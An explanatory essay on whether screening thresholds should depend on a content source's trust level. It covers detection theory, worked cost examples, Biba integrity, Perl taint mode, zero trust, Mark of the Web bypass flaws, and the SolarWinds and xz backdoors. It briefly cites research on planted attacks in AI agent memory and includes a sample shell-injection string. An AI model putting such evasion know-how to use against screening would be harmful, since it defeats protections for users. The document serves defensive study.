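# Trust-tiered detection thresholds: should screening depend on where content comes from?

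## How a detection threshold works and what the source changes

Spam filters, baggage scanners, card-fraud monitors and the filters that guard AI models all work in a similar way. A detector gives each incoming item a score, which tends to be higher for harmful items than for harmless ones. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it, for example by blocking it or holding it for human review. A uniform threshold is the same for every item, while a trust-tiered threshold varies with the trust level, or rank, that the system assigns to the item's source.

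Suppose an office receives two identically worded emails, each with an invoice attached and a request to pay it into a new bank account. One comes from a supplier the office has used for ten years, the other from an unfamiliar address. A detector that reads only the wording gives both emails the same score. Most people would look harder at the stranger's invoice. Should the filter also be stricter with the stranger's email, and if so, by how much? The supplier's record is evidence that its email is legitimate, but a fraudster who breaks into the supplier's mailbox benefits from that record too.

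### Two kinds of error

Detectors make mistakes because harmful and harmless items can get the same score. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who flags readings above 30 will flag some healthy people and miss some sick ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through.

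Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammography figures. If radiologists order further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they catch 80 of every 100 cancers and order unnecessary tests for 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2%, with the same images, raises those numbers to 95 and 50.

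A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of a detector's possible settings. It plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged, as the threshold moves from very strict standards of evidence (bottom left, where the detector flags almost nothing) to very lenient ones (top right, where it flags almost everything). A better detector has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves the operator to another point on the same curve. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, which is how many times more often a harmful item gets that score than a harmless one does. In the glaucoma illustration, the distribution curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the one for healthy eyes at a pressure of 30, so the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold is about 2.

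A uniform threshold at least prevents the wide variation that can arise when people choose their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

How often an alarm is right depends not only on the two error rates but also on the base rate, the share of all items from a source that are harmful. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If the false positive rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms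 would be real, and Axelsson expects that by then nobody would be paying attention to them.

Base rates can be low for untrusted sources too, because "untrusted" describes the source, and most of the text that comes from it may be harmless. In a test collection that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) used to study the memory of AI agents, harmless untrusted text outnumbered planted attacks by about sixteen to one.

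### The cost-minimising rule

Suppose an item has score x. Flagging it causes a loss only if the item is harmless, so the expected loss from flagging is the probability that it is harmless times the loss from a false positive. Passing it causes a loss only if the item is harmful, so the expected loss from passing is the probability that it is harmful times the loss from a miss. The operator should flag the item when passing it has the higher expected loss.

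Bayes' theorem supplies the probabilities. Write π for the source's base rate and L(x) for the likelihood ratio at score x. The odds that the item is harmful, given its score, are the odds before anyone looked, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds of harm = [π / (1 − π)] × L(x)

Putting the two steps together gives the rule. Flag the item when

L(x) > [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

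Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this in 1954 for detecting electronic signals in noise, and Swets and colleagues apply it to diagnosis. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The shorter form above gives the same answer if each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one.

The same rule has a second form, which matters later on. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, puts the threshold on the probability of harm instead of on the score. In the simple case where right decisions cost nothing, the operator flags whenever that probability exceeds

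cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

The threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, because the probability already accounts for it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. This is why a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, as in Elkan's example.

### What a source can change

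The most obvious thing that may change with the source is the base rate, and ignoring it led to poor medical decisions with early HIV blood tests. Manufacturers set the tests' thresholds when laboratories were using them to screen donated blood. Swets and colleagues report that the thresholds stayed the same as the tests spread to groups with very different infection rates. An estimated 30 per 100,000 low-risk blood donors were infected, compared with 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs of error are the same in both groups, the likelihood ratio at which a doctor should call a test positive is about 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors. Moving the threshold from one of these values to the other changes the false positive rate by about 50 percentage points, so no single threshold could have suited both groups.

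The source can also change how much harm a miss does. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a thief is worth $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of it. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. Similarly, an email from the finance director can set off a transfer that a stranger's email could not. So a miss may do the most harm for exactly the sources with the lowest base rates, where the low base rate favors a higher threshold and the greater harm favors a lower one.

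Aircraft inspection has the same tension. Missing a crack in a wing may kill everyone on board, which argues for flagging on slight evidence, but cracks are so rare that doing so would ground an unworkable number of sound planes. The rule multiplies the relative harm of the two errors by the relative frequency of the two conditions. Flach (2007), in a tutorial on ROC curves, notes that a decision-maker has no reason to keep these two ratios separate, since only their product matters. A source with a hundredth of the attacks, each doing a hundred times the damage, should therefore get practically the same threshold as other sources.

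The right threshold for a source also depends on what its harmless content looks like. A rough sea returns stronger radar echoes than a calm one, so a radar that keeps its false alarm rate constant has to raise its threshold there. Similarly, an office security team's harmless mail is full of malware names and copies of phishing messages, so a content detector gives it high scores. The detector may need a higher threshold for this mail just to stay usable, and it will still do badly, because the harmless and harmful items resemble each other more than they do in other mail. Calling this adjustment "trust" hides the reason for it, which is a weakness in the detector's measurements and not a difference in how trustworthy the source is.

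### A worked example with two sources

In this invented example, two sources send 500,000 items each and differ only in their base rate of attacks. The trusted source's items include 50 attacks (0.01%), and the untrusted source's include 5,000 (1%). For both sources, the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacks follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and a miss counts as a loss of 100.

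For these two curves, the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x − 2). The best threshold is therefore 1 + ½ ln K, where K is the right-hand side of the rule. For the trusted source, K is 9,999/100, or about 100, which gives a threshold of 3.30. For the untrusted source, K is 99/100 and the threshold is 0.99. An operator who has to use one threshold for both sources works from the pooled base rate of 5,050 in a million, which gives a K of 1.97 and a threshold of 1.34.

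| Source and policy | Threshold | Harmless items flagged | Attacks missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, uniform | 1.34 | 45,130 (9.0%) | 13 of 50 (25%) | 46,400 |
| Untrusted, uniform | 1.34 | 44,690 (9.0%) | 1,272 of 5,000 (25%) | 171,850 |
| Trusted, tiered | 3.30 | 240 (0.05%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 4,760 |
| Untrusted, tiered | 0.99 | 79,140 (16.0%) | 787 of 5,000 (16%) | 157,860 |

The tiered thresholds cost about 162,600 in total and the uniform one about 218,300. Tiering saves a quarter of the bill.

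Three quarters of that saving comes from flagging fewer items from the trusted source. Under the uniform threshold, only about one in 1,200 flags on trusted items is a real attack. The tiered threshold removes nearly 45,000 of those false alarms and misses about 32 more attacks, which is a good trade if a missed attack counts 100 times as much as a false alarm. However, it lets through nine out of ten attacks from the trusted source, and an operator who describes the trusted tier as "lighter screening" should probably say so more plainly.

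The false positive rate for honest outsiders rises from 9% to 16%. Screening flags roughly 34,500 more harmless items and catches about 480 more attacks, or 71 harmless items for each extra attack. This still lowers the total loss, because a missed attack counts as much as 100 false positives. But the rule minimises only the total, without considering who is affected, and an outsider whose message disappeared might not accept that tradeoff.

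The two sources would get almost identical screening if a missed attack through the trusted one did enough harm. If that harm equaled 10,000 false alarms instead of 100, the trusted source's best threshold would fall from 3.30 to 1.00.

### When attackers move

The example so far assumes that attackers don't switch sources, but the tiers give them a reason to. An attack has a 16% chance of getting through from the untrusted source and a 90% chance from the trusted one. Attackers don't need to know these numbers, because they can find the lighter check by probing. Airport screening raises the same concern.

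Suppose some of the 5,000 attackers take over trusted accounts and the thresholds stay fixed. Each attack that moves to a trusted account adds 0.746 expected misses (the difference between the two miss rates), which raises the cost by about 75. Under the uniform threshold, the cost stays the same because the check is the same for every account. The tiered system's cost was about 55,600 lower to begin with, so its advantage is gone once about 750 attackers (15%) have switched. If all 5,000 switch, its cost rises to about 535,700, well over twice the uniform figure.

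An operator who noticed the move could reset the thresholds. With 750 attackers switched, the best settings become 1.92 for the trusted source and 1.08 for the untrusted, at a total cost of about 196,500. This still beats the uniform threshold, and the best pair of settings can never do worse than it, because the operator can set both tiers to the same number. The loss therefore comes from leaving the thresholds unchanged after attackers switch. But even a prompt reset keeps well under half of the original saving, and only if somebody notices the switch.

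In this example, a better detector makes tiers less worthwhile, because the source helps most when the content is hard to judge. If harmful items had a mean score of 3 instead of 2, losses would be far lower under every policy, but the reduction from using tiers would shrink to about 23,500, and the break-even point would fall to about 525 switched attackers.

### Counting the source twice

Tiered thresholds on a score that ignores the source flag exactly the same items as a single threshold on a probability that includes it. Untrusted items are flagged on weaker evidence from their content, but the probability required is the same for both tiers. A trusted item that scores 3.30 has a likelihood ratio of 100 and prior odds of 1 to 9,999. An untrusted item that scores 0.99 has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and prior odds of 1 to 99. Both come out at odds of 1 to 100, a probability of 1/101, which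 is the threshold Elkan's formula gives.

Elkan also proves that a probability that is correct for one base rate can be converted to another by multiplying the odds of harm by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. The proof assumes that only the base rate differs between the two populations, so harmless items must look the same in both, and so must harmful ones. The office security team's mail breaks that assumption because it is full of malware names.

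Many detectors already take the sender as an input. Because of this equivalence, an operator who adds trust tiers on top of one counts the source twice. Swets and colleagues note that including the same information twice doubles its impact and distorts the final probability. This could happen in one case they describe. The University of Virginia's law school used to rank applicants by an index of college grades and admissions test scores, and the admissions committee then adjusted by hand for factors such as the quality of the college. A new index added the average test score and average grades of the college's students, and its correlation with first-year results rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The college was useful evidence, but a committee that kept giving extra credit by hand for a strong college would count that evidence twice.

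In the two-source example, suppose the detector's output is already the correct probability, with the source taken into account, but the operator mistakes it for a pooled figure and corrects for the source again. This raises the trusted source's threshold, measured on the content score, from 3.30 to 5.27 and lowers the untrusted source's from 0.99 to 0.65. The system now misses 99.9% of attacks from the trusted source, leaving that tier effectively unscreened, and flags 26% of honest outsiders' items. The total cost is about 176,800, which is worse than with the correct tiers but still better than with the uniform threshold. I suspect such an error would survive in practice because that total looks fine. However, it now takes only about 455 switched attackers to eliminate the advantage over the uniform threshold, compared with about 750 with the correct tiers.

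A single threshold on probability is the simpler design, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate. Elkan warns that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common kind of detector, tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank items correctly. For such detectors, he advises choosing the threshold by testing on real data. An operator can do that separately for each source if enough attacks from each have been found.

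### Why a trusted source's base rate is hard to learn

The worked example took the base rates as given. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* assumes instead that in fields such as fraud detection, estimates of costs and base rates may be imprecise and may change, and it offers a way to compare detectors without fixing either. That helps in choosing a detector, but setting a different threshold for each source still requires estimates of both, and the base rate is harder to estimate for the trusted source.

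Suppose an operator inspects n items from a source and finds no attacks. If the true base rate of attacks is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the base rate is below roughly 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this result, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

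The bound falls slowly as clean items accumulate. After 300 it is still 1%, the same as the untrusted source's base rate. After 1,000 it is 0.3%, and a threshold set by that figure would be 1.60, well below 3.30. To support the 0.01% assumed in the example, the operator needs 30,000 clean items in a row. Even a source with a base rate of exactly 0.01% would produce such a run only one time in twenty, because 30,000 of its items contain three attacks on average.

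All this assumes that the inspection would have found any attack that was there. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing the harms of medical treatments, tells readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives an everyday example. Hearing from 99% of a city's people that they had no burglaries is much better evidence that the city is safe than hearing it from 10% of them. If a detector catches only a fraction d of attacks, the bound becomes about 3/(nd). At the trusted source's threshold of 3.30, the detector catches just under 10% of attacks, so the bound from a clean record there is about ten times as high as it would be if the detector caught every attack.

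An operator who counts only the attacks the detector catches can end up almost switching the check off. At a threshold of 3.30, the detector catches about 5 of the trusted source's 50 attacks. If the operator follows up every flag and takes those 5 as the total, the estimated base rate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the rule raises the threshold to 4.45. At that setting the detector catches fewer than one attack in a hundred, so in the next period it will most likely catch none, which makes the source look even safer and leads the system to check it even less. The same mistake hardly matters for the untrusted source, because the detector catches about 4,200 of its 5,000 attacks and the threshold rises only from 0.99 to 1.08.

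The bias also hides how many attackers have moved. After 750 switch to the trusted source, it sends 800 attacks and the detector catches about 77, up from 5. An alert operator would notice the increase, but one who used 77 in the rule as the true total would lower the threshold only to 3.09, when the right setting is 1.92.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a diagnostic method. Swets and colleagues explain that the surest evidence of cancer is tissue from surgery, and most patients who have surgery already looked ill. A sample of confirmed cases therefore over-represents the easy ones. Attacks found because a detector flagged them are biased in the same way, so we can learn little from them about attacks with low scores.

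The operator can avoid this problem by fully inspecting a random sample of trusted items, whatever their scores. This is slow, because 30,000 items is 6% of everything the trusted source in the example sends. A small source doesn't send enough items for this to work. If a supplier sends 200 invoices a year and the operator checks them all and finds them genuine, this shows only that the supplier's base rate is probably below 1.5%, which is a weaker guarantee than the untrusted source's known 1%. No supplier of that size can qualify for a lighter check on its own record. The operator has to pool it with other suppliers and assume that they are alike, so a supplier whose mailbox a fraudster has just broken into gets the same threshold as the rest of the group.

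## How security engineering uses the origin of data

The cost rule for thresholds needs a base rate for each source, which operators often can't measure. Since the 1970s, security engineers have also used origin without a base rate, by labeling data according to its source and restricting what data with a low-trust label can affect, whatever it contains. This approach conflicts less than it seems to with an equally old tradition in the field, which holds that a system should check every request, even one from a trusted source.

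### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba set out the labelling approach in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security at the time dealt mainly with secrecy, and secrecy rules don't prevent sabotage. One of Biba's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so it can't be secret, but very few people should be able to change it because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba gave every file a separate integrity level.

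A file's integrity level reflects how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it. A running program has a level too, which depends mainly on how far the operator trusts its user. The best-known version of the model, the strict integrity policy, has one rule for reading and one for writing:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.
- A program may write to a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's.

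A further rule stops a program from calling on another program with a higher level.

The write rule prevents a low-integrity program from altering a high-integrity file directly. The read rule closes the indirect route, in which a trusted program reads low-integrity data and copies it into a high-integrity file. In Biba's proof, data moves from file A, through a program, into file B. Under the read rule, the program's level can't be higher than A's. Under the write rule, B's level can't be higher than the program's. So B's level can't be higher than A's, and the same reasoning holds over any number of steps. If the operator assigned the levels correctly, low-integrity data never reaches a high-integrity file.

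The drawback is that a high-level program can't read most of what is on the system. Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but after each read the program's level becomes the lower of its own level and the file's. For example, a top-level program that reads a middle-level file drops to the middle level and can no longer write to top-level files. The policy still prevents upward flow, but a program can lock itself out of a file it needs to finish its job. Its level never rises again, so the only remedy is to restart it. The MITRE report describes the policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior".

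Biba also describes a ring policy, which drops the read rule. Programs may read anything and keep their level, but they are responsible for validating what they read. Windows Vista introduced something similar when it ran Internet Explorer at a "Low" integrity level, so that an attacker who took over the browser shouldn't have been able to change system files. Another variant enforces no rules and only records, for each file, the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it. This is an early form of provenance, a record of where an item came from and which people or systems handled it.

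Strict integrity is an extreme kind of trust tier because it blocks or allows files by level alone, without anyone judging individual files. A high-level program can't read anything from a low-level source, so in a detector's terms, the rule has a 100% false positive rate and a zero miss rate on low-level files. For files at or above the program's own level, the false positive rate is zero and the miss rate is 100%. Operators can tolerate such a crude rule because the block is narrow, and low-level programs can still use the files that high-level ones can't.

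Labels cannot remove the need to trust people. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, points out that a program can introduce false information without reading anything, whereas it can leak a secret only after reading it. The read rule therefore doesn't stop a trusted user from making up data.

### Following one input through Perl's taint mode

The low-water-mark policy lowers a whole program's level if it reads less trusted data even once. Taint tracking instead labels individual values, so the program can keep using its clean data with full authority. Perl's taint mode, described in detail in the language's security manual, works this way.

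In taint mode, Perl marks data from outside the program as tainted, including command-line arguments, file contents and settings inherited from the program's environment. If an expression contains a tainted value, Perl normally treats the result as tainted too. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University explains that the taint belongs to the value, not to a particular variable, so copying the value doesn't remove it. If a program tries to use a tainted value in certain dangerous operations, such as running a system command or deleting a file, Perl stops it with a fatal error.

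Suppose a website's script asks customers for an email address and passes it to a mail program through the shell, the part of the operating system that interprets typed commands. The shell treats a semicolon as a break between commands. An attacker types "ann@example.com; rm *", hoping the shell will send the mail and then delete every file in the folder.

Perl taints this text when it arrives. The script joins it to the name of the mail program, which taints the whole command. When the script tries to pass the command to the shell, Perl stops the script before the command runs. It would also stop the script for a harmless address such as "ann@example.com", because it checks only the taint, not the content.

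To be useful, the script must be able to clear the taint, usually by matching the text against a pattern. One pattern in the manual accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots. The legitimate address passes, and Perl treats the text extracted by the match as clean. The attacker's text fails because it contains a semicolon, spaces and an asterisk. The script must also set its own list of folders where the shell looks for programs, because the existing list comes from outside and an attacker might have changed it to substitute a different mail program.

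The manual calls this clearing step "laundering" and warns that Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is any good, so a pattern that accepts any text also clears the taint. This is the basic form of provenance laundering, in which untrusted content passes through a trusted step and comes out with a higher trust level. The higher level is justified only if the pattern examines the content.

Perl's tracking has other gaps. A value loses its taint when a program uses it as a key in a lookup table. If a script uses a tainted value to choose between two fixed pieces of text, Perl treats the result as clean, even though an outsider controlled the choice. Perl also raises false alarms, rejecting some commands that its manual describes as harmless, because tracking taint more precisely would slow every program down.

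According to the manual, taint mode helps programmers who trust their own code but not the people who use it. It isn't meant for running a program whose author might be malicious.

### The confused deputy

A system can know who sent a request and still go wrong by checking it against someone else's permissions. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

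The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had permissions from both the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given request.

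The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and Tymshare would have to update the compiler whenever it added another. The company added a way for programs to state which of their two authorities they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

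Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no token for it. The compiler would write using the permission in the customer's token, so it couldn't accidentally use its own.

The confused deputy problem is closely related to Biba's, because in both a trusted program carries an untrusted party's influence somewhere that party couldn't reach directly. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks and worked out how it relates to integrity rules for information flow.

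### Checking every request

The tradition that seems to oppose this labelling goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during startup, recovery and maintenance, when designers may be tempted to leave checks out.

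They are also wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system relies on outdated results until it updates all of them. An allowlist of trusted suppliers is one such stored result, and it still includes a supplier after a fraudster breaks into that supplier's mailbox.

For years, many large organisations treated their internal networks as safe. A firewall separated the network from the internet, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of systems. Attackers who got past the firewall could often move from one machine to the next with little resistance. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes an alternative called zero trust, in which an organisation should assume that an attacker is already on its network. Requests from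 inside must meet the same security requirements as requests from outside, because network location alone does not imply trust.

Despite its name, zero trust security still considers the source of a request. Rose and colleagues describe a "trust algorithm" that decides each request using evidence about the user, the device, their past behavior and the sensitivity of the resource. One version combines the evidence into a confidence score and grants access if the score exceeds a threshold set for that resource. (A high score is good here, unlike a detector's score for harm.) For the same request, an organisation's own device may get a higher score than someone else's if the system can verify its identity. Network location can also count as evidence, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

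The guide favors algorithms that also consider recent history. If an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, the system can raise an alert even though each request is within the employee's role. This helps against stolen accounts, which look trustworthy by every other measure. The guide also warns that a system becomes hard to use if it keeps asking people to prove their identity during normal work.

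### Where the two approaches conflict

Biba's model depends on complete mediation. The MITRE report assumes a component called a reference monitor that controls whether each program may access each file, and its first required property is that it covers every access. If a program could reach a file without going through the monitor, the proof that data never flows upward would fail.

Saltzer and Schroeder note that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Hardy's story shows how hard that can be. The operating system at Tymshare checked the request to open the billing file and correctly identified the compiler as the program making it, but it had no way to detect that a customer had supplied the file's name.

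Using data's origin conflicts with zero trust only when a trusted origin exempts an item from a check. A system can follow zero trust and still label a stranger's file as low-integrity and restrict what the file can do. It would violate zero trust if it skipped the malware scan on a colleague's file because the file came over the office network.

Trust-tiered thresholds are harder to classify. In the earlier two-source example, the detector scored every item, so the operator formally checked everything, but the trusted tier let nine out of ten attacks through. For complete mediation to be meaningful, an operator needs a minimum check that every item must pass, however trusted its source, and needs to know how many attacks that check catches.

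One workable combination is to let a poor origin add any restriction but let a good origin remove only the checks above the minimum. The system should also verify a good origin again for each session and let that verification expire, as zero trust requires. Tiering then saves less, but an attacker who takes over a trusted account does less damage to the operator.

Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but someone should review whether it accounts for the problem the principle warns about. A lighter screening tier for trusted sources deserves such a review.

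### The Mark of the Web

Windows has used an origin label on downloaded files for about two decades. When a browser or email program saves a file from the internet, it normally attaches a hidden note called the Mark of the Web. The note sits in a data stream separate from the file's main contents. It includes a number for the zone the file came from, such as 3 for the internet, and often the web address as well.

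Several checks depend on the mark. When someone opens a marked program, Windows SmartScreen looks up the file's reputation with Microsoft and warns the user if it is unknown or known to be harmful. Microsoft Office opens marked documents in Protected View, a read-only mode that isolates them from the rest of the computer. In 2022 Office also began to block macros in marked files by default. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals had used them for years to install malware. Users could previously run them by clicking a button in a bar at the top of the document, but Microsoft removed that button for marked files.

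The macro rule works like Perl's taint mode. Office blocks a macro because of where the file came from, without trying to work out whether the macro is harmful, so it blocks even a macro that only adds up a column of figures. A user who trusts the file can clear the mark by ticking "Unblock" in the file's properties. Office then treats the file as trusted even if it is unsafe, much as Perl does with data that has passed through a careless pattern.

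Perl taints outside data automatically, and a programmer has to act to remove the taint, whereas Windows relies on each program that handles a file to attach the mark or pass it on. If any of those programs fails to, the file looks as if it had been created on the computer, and the checks that depend on the mark don't run.

Saltzer and Schroeder warn against this kind of design in their principle of fail-safe defaults. They recommend refusing access unless it is explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains. When the default is to allow access, a mistake such as losing a mark lets something through, and nobody may notice.

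Files can lose the mark without any attack. The hidden stream exists only on certain file systems, so copying a file to an ordinary USB stick usually removes it. After Microsoft announced the macro change, many attackers avoided the mark by switching from Office documents to disk images, which Windows opens as if they were separate drives. The image carried the mark, but the files inside it didn't until Microsoft changed this in November 2022.

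Archive programs, which pack several files into one, have the same difficulty. When a user unpacks a marked archive, the program has to copy the mark to every file that comes out. The free program 7-Zip gained this ability in 2022, but versions before 24.09 had a flaw (CVE-2025-0411). If an attacker put one archive inside another, 7-Zip didn't copy the mark to the files in the inner archive, so a victim who opened one of them got no SmartScreen warning.

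The security company Trend Micro found criminals using the flaw against Ukrainian organisations in September 2024. The developer released a fix that November, and the flaw became public in January 2025. 7-Zip doesn't update itself, so users stayed exposed until they installed the new version by hand. Some of the attackers' emails came from hijacked accounts at Ukrainian government bodies and businesses, so the recipients saw a familiar sender, and the file gave Windows no indication that it came from outside.

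A similar flaw in another archive program, WinRAR, became public in April 2025 as CVE-2025-31334. An archive could contain a link to a program, and if the user opened the link from within WinRAR, versions before 7.11 ignored the program's mark. This flaw was harder to exploit because creating such a link on Windows normally requires administrator rights.

The mark is still useful despite these cases. It takes almost no resources, and it let Microsoft block a very common kind of attack without needing to recognise malicious macros. But a missing mark doesn't mean that a file came from somewhere safe, so antivirus software should still scan unmarked files.

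### Malicious code from genuine sources

Even a label that nobody could remove or forge would not be enough to catch all harmful content, because some can come from a genuine and trusted source. Software companies usually use a secret key to add a digital signature to their updates. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nothing in it has changed since.

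SolarWinds makes Orion, software that large companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added their own code while the software was being assembled. SolarWinds then distributed the result with its own valid signatures between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye discovered the malicious code that December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

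The attack on xz, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, took more patience. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work to the project, whose maintainer was struggling to keep up. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed him to share control. Over about two years, Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on affected servers.

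Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about a month later because remote logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

Jia Tan's record also shows a limit of the rule of three from the previous section, which turns a run of clean items into an upper bound on a source's base rate. The rule assumes that each item has the same chance of being an attack. But someone who plans to attack once, after earning enough trust, has a clean record until then, so the record is almost useless for predicting the next item. Jia Tan also used the clean record to gain the trust that made the attack possible.

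Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, in which a mechanism needs two keys held by different people, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it. Jia Tan, however, could prepare and publish a release alone. Part of the backdoor was in the published package but not in the public code repository, so a second person who compared the two before release might well have noticed it.

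### Authenticity, integrity and safety

Both attacks exploited a confusion among three properties. An item is authentic if it comes from the source it claims. It has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorization. It is safe if using it will do no harm. A valid signature is good evidence of authenticity and integrity, but it does not directly show that the item is safe.

| Item | Authentic? | Unaltered? | Safe? |
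|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice forged in a supplier's name | No | Yes, since the fraudster sent it | No |
| Fraudster's invoice from a supplier's hijacked mailbox | The mailbox is genuine but the writer isn't | Yes, since the fraudster sent it | No |
| SolarWinds update | Yes | Only after signing | No |
| Backdoored xz release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Useful program from an unknown website | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

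An integrity check can detect only changes made after the version it checks against. Attackers altered the SolarWinds software before the company signed the update, so checking the signature could not detect the change. Signing earlier or checking the build system might have exposed it. No such check would have helped with xz, because the person who published the release intended it to contain a backdoor.

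In the MITRE report, Biba defines a system as having integrity if it can be relied on to keep to a defined code of behavior, whether or not that behavior is good. A backdoor that keeps doing exactly what its author intended therefore has integrity. Biba assumes that someone outside the system has already established that the software works properly, and his rules then protect it from later tampering.

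In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define "authenticate" as verifying who is making a request, and "certify" as checking that a security mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. Certification can mean reading the code line by line, so it is tempting to rely instead on authentication, which is usually quick and automatic.

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 files labeled as updates from one vendor. A hundred are forgeries, and one is a genuine update containing a backdoor. Checking signatures removes the forgeries, and the base rate of attacks among the remaining files falls from about 1% to about 0.01%. Under the cost rule, the operator could then raise the threshold for scanning the contents of signed updates.

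However, the attack that remains is likely to be the worst one, because every customer installs the vendor's real updates and often gives them wide permissions. If it does a hundred times as much harm as a typical forgery, the greater harm cancels out the lower probability of an attack, and the threshold should stay about where it was.

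## Airport screening: profiles and trusted travellers

A passport, like the signature on a software update, is evidence of identity but not of safety. Airports still have to decide how much less they can search passengers whose identity is well established, and researchers have modelled how attackers would respond to that decision.

In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a RAND Corporation working paper, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) distinguish two ways of treating passengers unequally. Profiling means searching people harder if they seem riskier than average, while a trusted traveller programme allows lighter searches for people who seem safer. Under both, some passengers get a lighter check than others, and the outcome depends on how many attackers can get into the lightly checked group.

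### How CAPS chose passengers

In 1997 a White House commission chaired by Vice-President Al Gore recommended using existing computer records to separate a small minority of passengers who deserved extra attention from the large majority who posed little risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Northwest Airlines finished the first version of the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) in 1998, and the FAA deployed it in 1999. The government kept the details secret, but in *Carnival Booth*, a paper written for a course at MIT, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pieced together how it worked from news reports, interviews with airport staff and congressional records.

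When a passenger checked in, CAPS compared their ticket purchase history with a secret profile and calculated a "threat index". It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, somewhere between the top 3% and the top 8%. The threshold therefore depended on the other passengers' scores, so the same person could be flagged on one flight but not on another. CAPS also flagged a small share of passengers at random, because the commission didn't want any one group to be singled out.

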